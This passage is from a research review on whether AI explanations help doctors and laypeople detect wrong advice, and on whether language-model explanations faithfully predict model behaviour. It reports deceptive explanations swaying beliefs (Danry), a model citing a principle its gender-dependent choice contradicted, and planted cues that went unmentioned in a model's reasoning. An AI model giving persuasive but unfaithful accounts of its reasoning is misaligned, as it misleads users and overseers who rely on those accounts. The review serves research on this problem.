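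Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues read this as resilience, meaning that the doctors relied on their training and disregarded the AI's errors. But the doctors' low accuracy without AI could also explain this. Suppose a doctor mistakes a Lyme disease rash for eczema, then changes her answer to pityriasis rosea, a different rash, because the AI wrongly suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed because her first answer was also wrong.

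By a rough calculation, the AI's wrong predictions had little room to do harm. The 153 doctors saw about 2.5 wrong predictions each, or about 380 in total. If they were right without help on 11.5% of those cases, the AI could have changed a right answer to a wrong one in only about 44. Only about half the doctors gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so such a change could have been observed in perhaps 22 cases. The result is compatible with resilience to wrong predictions, but accuracy alone cannot establish it on a task this hard.

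Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. They relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The written explanations also helped doctors judge how likely they were to be right, which gives them a better idea of when to ask a colleague. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and her accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI.

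The same researchers gave 623 laypeople an easier task, telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Without help, they were right 69.7% of the time, so wrong advice could change many correct answers to incorrect ones. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding written explanations increased the gain to 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points without explanations and 21.1 with them. The explanations made the AI's advice more influential whether it was right or wrong, which is close to the definition of a persuasive explanation.

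In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu sums up the two experiments by saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The laypeople's results support the claim about beginners, but the doctors' diagnoses were no better with written explanations than with the prediction alone. The two groups also faced different tasks. Explanations may mislead doctors too. When doctors saw the AI's answer before forming their own, the share who were right only on cases where the AI was right rose, and it rose most, by 19.0 points, with written explanations.

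### Marks on the image

Before language models could write reasons, most clinical experiments with images explained the AI's advice by marking or comparing pictures. Jabbour and colleagues published the largest test of whether such explanations help clinicians spot a faulty model in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They reviewed written cases with chest radiographs and judged how likely it was that a patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways.

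The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. Clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 percentage points above their unaided baseline when they used an ordinary model, and 4.4 points when they also saw explanations, Healthcare Dive reports. With a biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 points. The drop was 2.3 points smaller when they saw explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account of the same trial, reports that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have taken these highlights as a warning, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary users do with the silly commas, but judging by their accuracy, most did not.

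An explanation in a doctor's own vocabulary might be easier to check than a coloured patch. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) built a system that looks for the features dermatologists use. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of these features, and it explains the diagnosis by naming them in a short text and outlining them on the image. The researchers trained it on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated, and its accuracy on test images was 81%.

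A group of 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without the system, then with its diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2% in the three phases. Accuracy clearly rose with the system's diagnosis, but the further gain with explanations was too small to distinguish from chance (P = 0.34). The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system both rose significantly when they saw the explanations.

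Doctors also agreed with the system more often when they saw explanations, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but that 4.8-point increase is uncertain (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). If the system was right on about four in five images, agreement with correct advice rose by only about 2 points. These results fit mildly persuasive explanations better than informative ones, though they don't rule out either.

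Trust rose most where the system's explanations overlapped with the clinicians' own, as Herman's argument about expectations would predict. It can be sensible to trust a colleague who notices the same features you do, but that agreement can also mean that you both miss the same things.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) describes a follow-up experiment with a better result for explanations. The 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with the AI's diagnosis and explanation than with the diagnosis alone (P = 0.013). The earlier experiment had found slightly larger gains among clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, but the follow-up found no such link. Together, the experiments suggest that explanations of this kind improve accuracy slightly on average, but this does not show that the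 dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors.

In other image experiments too, the AI's answer helps a good deal and the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the pixels that had influenced the prediction. Only the first increase was statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias.

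Averages can also hide opposite effects in different doctors. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. When the sonographers also saw explanations, some did worse than with the predictions alone. With ten participants, it is hard to say who benefits and why.

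The kind of explanation also matters. In a 2022 experiment on chest X-rays, 220 US physicians received advice with either a local or a global explanation. Local explanations drew boxes around the areas of the image the advice was based on, while global ones showed the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists wrote all the advice and explanations to resemble those of a good AI system. Each physician saw six cases with correct advice and two with incorrect advice.

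When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis more often with boxes (92.8% of cases) than with example images (85.3%). When it was wrong, they did so in only 23.6% of cases with boxes and 26.1% with example images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also settled on the AI's answer faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate advice with boxes as more useful or feel surer of their diagnoses. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

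Press coverage of a large recent trial on brain scans has been more optimistic. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reported on the trial in October 2026, after its publication in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) had described the same trial two years earlier. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced participants, some of them physicians in other fields and some still in training, each looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. They read the same scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was wrong in 20% of cases.

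The most quoted result covers only cases in which the advice was right. In those cases, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with annotated advice as without AI. This figure combines the effect of the annotations with that of the advice itself, and correct advice would help even if the annotations did nothing.

Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. That is a considerable benefit for a patient whose haemorrhage a tired doctor would have missed, but the researchers do not claim that annotations also help doctors reject wrong advice.

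They also concluded that underreliance did more harm in their trial than overreliance. This tempers the worry about doctors who defer too much, and the CORA results support it, since those physicians would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answers. But the conclusion depends partly on the mix of cases. With 40 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice.

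### How far the results can be compared

These experiments differ in ways that affect what they could have found.

| Experiment | Share of wrong advice | Doctor's own answer before the advice | Same advice without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | 12.5% | Yes | No |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology | 20–35% | No | Yes, with GPT-4's accuracy differing |
| Xu and colleagues, skin photographs | About 21% | For about half the doctors | Yes |
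| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma | About a fifth | Yes, in an earlier phase | Yes, in an earlier phase |
| Chest X-rays, 220 physicians | 25% | No | No |
| Gaube and colleagues, brain scans | 20% | In a separate session | Yes |

None of the six studies combines a recorded first answer from every doctor, random assignment to advice with or without an explanation, and a large number of wrong recommendations. The CORA study provides the strongest evidence about how individual doctors changed their minds, but it had no group without citations. The radiology experiment had such a group but didn't record what its members thought before they saw GPT-4's answer. A radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have been misled by it or made the mistake independently.

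Some favourable studies contain no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covers only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge. Such a study cannot show whether explanations inform people or only persuade them. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), an early experiment with explanations from language models, doctors said whether each of 500 diagnoses was a valid hypothesis, first with an explanation and later without one. The difference between the two rounds measures only how much explanations change the approval rate.

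Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased the models in their trial so that there would be enough wrong advice to study. Explanations should have been most useful here, because the models' reasons were visibly bad. But a biased model errs consistently, whereas a good system's mistakes are scattered and may come with reasons that look ordinary. The failure of explanations with biased models isn't encouraging, but we can't infer from it how often they fail with good systems.

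Better models will make this kind of research harder because they give fewer wrong answers. The CORA study drew its sample from a larger set of questions, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 92.7% correctly without sources and 93.0% with them. If the 46 physicians had used GPT-5, they would have seen wrong answers in about 7% of their decisions instead of 12.5%, and the two small groups in the table of citation ratings would probably have been about half the size.

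Researchers can work around a shortage of wrong recommendations by changing the explanation while leaving the recommendation alone. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small exploratory test of this kind. Clinicians chose an insulin dose by themselves, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw it again with an explanation that listed how much each feature of the patient had contributed to it. In ten cases, without telling the clinicians, the researchers had shuffled these contributions so that the explanation made no clinical sense. If doctors accept a dose as readily with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, the content of the explanation can't be what convinces them. Ten cases are too few for a firm answer, but the method would work with any system, including one that is almost never wrong.

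Chanda and colleagues propose a further experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. Unlike their own study, this experiment could show whether apparent support causes physicians to give up right answers.

Almost all of this evidence concerns diagnosis, where a biopsy or a later scan can often show who was right. Treatment choices are harder to score. Jacobs and colleagues found that their recommendations did not significantly improve the choice of antidepressants, but they could judge those choices only against expert consensus. Many of the CORA questions were about treatment, but each had one official answer.

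The participants also worked from prepared cases and had no patients to look after, which could make wrong advice either harder or easier to catch than in a clinic. The doctors who diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph could not feel the rash or ask about a recent tick bite, either of which might have exposed a wrong suggestion. But they also had no patients waiting. Yesil lists interruptions, fatigue and legal liability among the pressures missing from the brain-scan trial. Physicians in the CORA study had to rate every cited passage before they could proceed, whereas a doctor who is behind schedule may not open one at all.

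## Why do explanations raise agreement with wrong advice?

In the experiment on moles, laypeople accepted more of the AI's wrong answers when it gave written reasons for them. Readers may take the reasons as a sign that the system is competent, study them instead of the case, or decide that checking isn't worth the effort. The reasons may also support only one side, or appear before readers have formed their own view. Several of these causes can act at once, and some have much better evidence than others.

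### Reasons as a sign of competence

A long, fluent explanation can seem to come from someone who knows the subject. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how an explanation's length affects people's confidence in a language model's answers. The questions were either trivia or difficult multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly. In the main experiment, 179 people saw each answer with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a brief statement of how sure the model was. They then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

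People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

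The explanations also left out the probability that a language model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' default explanations, their estimates reached AUCs of only about 0.59 to 0.60.

Most participants had little knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Someone who can't judge an explanation's content has to rely mostly on how it reads, so length may matter less to an expert.

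If people agree because an explanation reads well, more persuasive writing should make them agree more. Marusich and colleagues tested this by giving 320 people, in four groups of 80, GPT-4o's predictions about students' results and incomes. Before collecting data, they registered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would raise agreement and lower accuracy. The neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty.

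The data supported neither hypothesis. Accuracy stayed about the same, and only the neutral explanations raised agreement significantly compared with predictions alone (P = 0.03). The increase with the persuasive style fell just short of significance. People's confidence predicted their accuracy about equally well in every group. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative wording, which may have put readers off.

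Those analyses were planned. The separate comparison of reliance on right and wrong predictions and the count of people who were more accurate than GPT-4o were exploratory, because the researchers had not registered hypotheses about them. About 30% of people were more accurate than GPT-4o when given predictions alone or with neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, but this gap could be due to chance.

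The participants also learned after every judgment whether they had been right, so they had repeated chances to notice that a sensible explanation could accompany a wrong prediction. Those who read neutral explanations still followed GPT-4o more often than people who saw no reasons. Together with the results on length, this suggests that people respond more to the presence of reasons than to forceful wording. The reasons may not need much content. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which "placebic" explanations, which are phrased as reasons but add nothing useful, increased trust.

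Their own used-car experiment found a similar response to agreement within the AI system. When the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them barely changed either rate.

People seem to have treated agreement between the verdicts as confirmation, but the researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

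### Reading instead of checking

Reading an explanation takes some attention that might otherwise go to the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking glasses to see where hospital staff looked while they revised a shift plan. The 16 participants were mostly ward managers and their assistants, who draw up such plans as part of their job. Software suggested six changes, such as giving a nurse the day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

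When the reasons were on screen, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking and mainly reassured participants.

That interpretation goes beyond the data. More text in one part of the screen will naturally attract a larger share of people's attention, and the absolute time that participants spent on the plan did not change reliably. They also accepted almost the same number of suggestions either way, 4.44 with no reasons and 4.50 with them. The researchers did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so nobody can say whether participants missed errors that they would otherwise have caught. (Three of the 16 did not notice the explanations at all.)

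Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose research Mishra and colleagues discuss, found that people who could see how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice large mistakes, apparently because they focused on the model's reasoning rather than the case.

People who check less don't necessarily decide faster. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only once the whole text was on screen. They may have been weighing the prediction against the facts about the student or just rereading the explanation, and response times can't distinguish the two.

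### When checking is worth the effort

Failing to check advice can be a sensible choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. As a rough rule, checking pays when

chance the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × cost of the error > effort of checking

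Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches half of the errors, and each error costs a participant 50 cents. A check is worth 5 cents on average, and a participant who doesn't think that is worth the effort will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation can encourage checking by reducing the effort or making errors easier to see. If it does neither but makes the advice seem more likely to be right, people will check less.

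Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check someone else's reasons for an answer about a passage of text, a person has to read the passage as carefully as if she were answering the question herself.

The first of five studies tested this idea with mazes. The 340 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

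The highlighting did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), but it led people to accept fewer of them in large mazes (50 by 50). A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the highlighted route saves little work. In a large maze, checking whether the route crosses a wall is quicker than solving the maze. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, so they were right about the direction of the effect but underestimated how hard a task must be before it appears.

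The later studies varied two other factors: how hard the explanation was to check and how much a correct answer paid. Some people received the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which is much harder to check than a line on the maze. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when correct answers paid more. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people defer to explanations automatically.

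But a line through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong, and few real explanations contain anything so decisive. The paragraph about poor sleep and lost weight, for example, can't settle whether mirtazapine is the right drug. Mishra and colleagues interpret their results using a related argument from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), that explanations help most when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer. Fok and Weld conclude that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

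The written explanations in the used-car experiment fit this account. They described how the AI judged the price but added no evidence about the car, so a buyer who doubted the AI's judgment still had to work out a fair price herself.

### Reasons on one side only

Researchers usually obtain explanations by asking a language model for a verdict and then for its reasons. When Marusich and colleagues did this, the model gave reasons for whichever prediction it had made. A reader then sees arguments for the recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, and has to think of the objections herself.

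In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify extracts from news articles as left, centre or right, first alone and then with a label and an explanation from a GPT-4 model. Some people read a one-sentence explanation, and others read three bullet points that the researchers had told the model to base on "the strongest and most obvious indicators" for its label.

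The odds that people changed their answer were about three times as high with the bullet points as with the single sentence. Agreement with the model rose from 59.1% to 75.3% among people who read the bullet points, and from 63.4% to 68.3% among those who read one sentence. People also became more confident after seeing the model's output, whether or not its label matched the publisher's usual political classification, which it did only about half the time.

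The experiment can't measure overreliance, because a reader who changes her mind about a newspaper article's political slant may not be wrong. Slant is partly a matter of interpretation, and the publisher's usual classification may not suit every article. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of one-sidedness, because the brief and detailed explanations both supported the model's label, and the detailed ones were about twice as long. A direct test would use explanations of equal length, giving some readers the case for a recommendation and others the cases for and against it.

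Some explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues included reasons for doubt. In one physics question, the right answer was that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told the model to sound unsure, it gave this answer but added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. That objection was wrong, since carts stuck together must move together. Across the experiment, people were less confident in answers when the model sounded unsure. Readers respond to reasons against an answer, but they may not notice when those reasons are bad.

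Deceptive explanations can be even more persuasive, because a writer who can invent facts has more ways to make a case. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Marusich and colleagues used explanations that were not deceptive in this sense, since they supported the predictions that GPT-4o had actually made. But a reader who relies on the text alone may find an honest defence of a wrong prediction just as persuasive.

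### Advice before evidence

Advice can also change how people understand evidence they see later. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 people who reported working as doctors to treat patients with an invented disease. The participants read that an AI system had classified the patients as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. They then saw 60 patients, 30 of each kind, one at a time. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

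The classification was meaningless because the drug had the same effect on both kinds of patient. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Share given the drug, "high sensitivity" | Share given the drug, "low sensitivity" | Average rating, "high sensitivity" | Average rating, "low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
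|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked (105 doctors) | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug that did nothing (118 doctors) | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced the treatment decisions, and those decisions determined what the doctors could learn. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so she had very little to compare the drug with. She would also have seen about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because she had given more of the "high sensitivity" group a drug that worked. The label would have seemed correct to a doctor who did not allow for this.

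The second experiment is harder to explain this way, since 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctor did. But the doctor would have seen about 16 "high sensitivity" patients take the drug and recover, and only about 8 "low sensitivity" patients. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people come to believe a treatment works when they give it often and patients often recover. In both experiments, doctors who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for that group, which fits this suggestion but does not prove it.

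The doctors' deference may have been partly reasonable, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI system was untested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the recoveries should still have affected the doctors' ratings of the drug, even if following the labels seemed prudent at first. A less artificial task might have given different results, as doctors normally know much more about their patients than a single label.

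Neither experiment included explanations, so the results concern only the effect of early advice. Explanations may strengthen that effect, since the doctors in the dermatology experiments deferred most to an early answer when it came with a written explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of those experiments from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes this deference as a form of automation bias.

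### When agreement rises mainly with right advice

Explanations sometimes increase agreement with right advice more than with wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance, while rejection of wrong verdicts stayed about level. Showing separate verdicts had a worse result, reducing rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting words in hotel reviews had much the same effect as the written explanations.

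With explanations, acceptance rose by 4.7 percentage points for right verdicts and 2.3 points for wrong ones. Someone choosing how to present a mostly reliable system could fairly count this in favour of explanations. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were informative, because the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the effect of explanations on the odds of rejecting a wrong verdict runs from a 31% decrease to a 20% increase.

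People who know more about a subject seem less likely to accept wrong advice about it. When the AI was wrong about a car, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject its verdict. In the Columbia account, Xu similarly says that experienced doctors can compare an explanation with what they already know, but for a less experienced reader "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". This would explain the harm to laypeople in the dermatology experiments, although the doctors' task was different and much harder.

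People's agreement with wrong advice also depends on whether its explanation is visibly worse. In the mazes, only a wrong suggestion produced a route through a wall. Mishra and colleagues cite another experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect outputs. Their own explanations were not visibly worse when the AI was wrong. Disagreement between the AI's separate verdicts was not a sign of error either, because the AI was right just as often when its verdicts disagreed as when they agreed.

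Steyvers and colleagues found that even readers who know little about a subject can benefit when the tone of an explanation is a useful guide to whether the answer is right. In their main experiment, the model's explanations sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers later selected the judgments in which the wording happened to match the probability that the model had assigned to its answer. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the default explanations, for all three models.

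## Does a convincing explanation tell people what the system would do in another case?

An explanation can help a doctor catch an error by showing her what a recommendation depends on. Suppose software recommends drug A over drug B for an elderly woman, and explains that her kidneys work poorly and the body removes drug B through the kidneys. The doctor remembers that the woman was badly dehydrated on the day of her blood test and has since recovered. If the recommendation depends on kidney function, it is based on an outdated test result, and the doctor should repeat the test before choosing. But if the software chose drug A because of the woman's age, a new test would not change the recommendation, and the explanation has misled the doctor about what the recommendation depends on.

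Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the system would output if the input were different. To test it, a researcher shows an observer the explanation and a changed input, asks for a prediction of the new output, then runs the system on that input and compares the result with the prediction. For example, a doctor might predict a system's recommendations for five variations on the same patient.

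| Changed patient | Doctor's prediction | Software's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal kidneys | B | B |
| Ten years younger, poor kidneys | A | A |
| 20 kg heavier, poor kidneys | A | A |
| Ten years older, normal kidneys | B | A |
| Poor kidneys, allergic to A | Cannot tell | Not counted |

Researchers usually report two measures:

- Precision = correct predictions ÷ cases where the explanation supports a prediction. Here it is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.
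- Generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of those cases.

Generality is low here because the four patients are nearly identical women. It would be higher if the software had explained that, when a patient's kidneys work poorly, it avoids every drug the kidneys remove. The doctor could then predict its choices for other drugs and diseases. The one wrong prediction suggests that age matters in a way the explanation left out.

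### Precision and plausibility

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, first applied this test to explanations that language models write in their own words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, and they also chose the better of two responses to a post. They explained themselves either before or after answering. Language models then wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation, and crowd workers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. (On the second task, GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers, after a check that it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.)

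One question was whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers the related question.

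Precision was 77% to 84% on the factual questions and 85% to 93% on the choice between responses. Guessing would be right about half the time on either task. Explaining before answering was not clearly better than explaining afterwards, although one might expect reasoning that comes first to reveal more about the answer.

The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Across the four explanations of each question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388, so disagreement between raters can't easily explain this result. Chen and colleagues conclude that RLHF, which rewards what people approve of, may not make explanations more precise.

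That conclusion is an inference, because the researchers compared finished explanations and did not train a model for approval. Each precision score was also a rough estimate based on only about six usable questions, so the study could have missed a modest correlation. Still, there is no sign in the data that choosing the more convincing explanation would also select the more precise one.

More fluent wording does not seem to help much either. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked one language model to predict how another would answer a second question about the same passage. A stiff, fixed template naming the sentence that had most influenced the first answer raised exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as a smooth sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. The rewriting may have lost useful detail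 that the smoother wording did not make up for.

### Better than no explanation?

In the kidney example, a doctor who ignored the explanation and assumed the software would always recommend drug A would also have been right in three of four cases. A precision of 75% therefore doesn't show that the explanation helped. Chen and colleagues did not compare their readers with readers who saw only the answer.

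Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. They measured the share of a reader's errors that the explanation removes:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 80% of outputs without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 language models on seven datasets. In most tasks, the model made a yes-or-no judgment about a person based on a short list of features, such as whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, or whether her breast cancer would return. Five language models acted as readers and predicted the tested model's judgment in a similar case, usually a real one from the same dataset that differed in one or two features.

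Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

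Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. For breast cancer, this happened about 1.8 times as often when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average gain may not be enough assurance where safety is critical. A doctor who relies on an explanation for one patient can't tell from the average whether it is misleading.

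Some predictions fail because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of faithfulness for overlooking this. Mayne and colleagues found that, for two models, a reader who always knew the most likely answer would have reached gains of 78% and 91%. The measured gains were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

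Most of the gain also doesn't depend on the explanation coming from the model that made the judgment. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain, originally between 30% and 36%, fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained, so most of it came from information that another capable model could supply, such as which features usually matter in heart disease.

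### Training models to be predictable

Developers could train models to write explanations that better predict their behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its written reasoning let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it and trained on a version that passed.

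In one setting, the researchers planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The model's reasoning had to show whether the cue had changed its answer. Training raised the simulator's score by about 35 points on a measure that accounts for both missed influence and false alarms. On one dataset, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

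In the other setting, a language model wrote varied questions related to the original, and training raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more revealing reasoning. Gains in one setting did not carry over to the other. Training on cues that favoured an answer also helped little with cues against one.

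In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour. They searched language models' responses to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, and an AI investigator then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, one model misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30.

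The researchers trained two models on the results in two ways. Training them to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change their behaviour improved their answers substantially, including on kinds of prompts absent from the training. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Before training, their explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits. After training, they helped weak models but misled strong ones, because many of the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were wrong.

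| Study | What the reader had to predict | Reader | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to related questions | People and GPT-4 | No baseline without explanations | 77–93% precision |
| Mayne and colleagues, 2026 | Judgments on similar cases | Five language models | Answer without explanation | Removed 11–37% of errors |
| Hase and Potts, planted cues | Answer without the cue | A language model | Reasoning before training | About 35 points better |
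| Hase and Potts, related questions | Answers to varied questions | A language model | Reasoning before training | About 2 points better |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of edits on odd behaviour | Five language models, weak to strong | Conversation without explanation | Helped weak readers, misled strong ones |

Differences between the tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. A patient in the heart disease dataset has a handful of named features, and an explanation that picks out the important ones will often predict the next judgment. Few people would guess that the name of a function's input causes an arithmetic error, and the model's explanation has to identify that cause among everything else in a long conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference explains their less favourable results. Hase and Potts also deliberately kept related questions on which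 the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator could not succeed just by working out its own answer.

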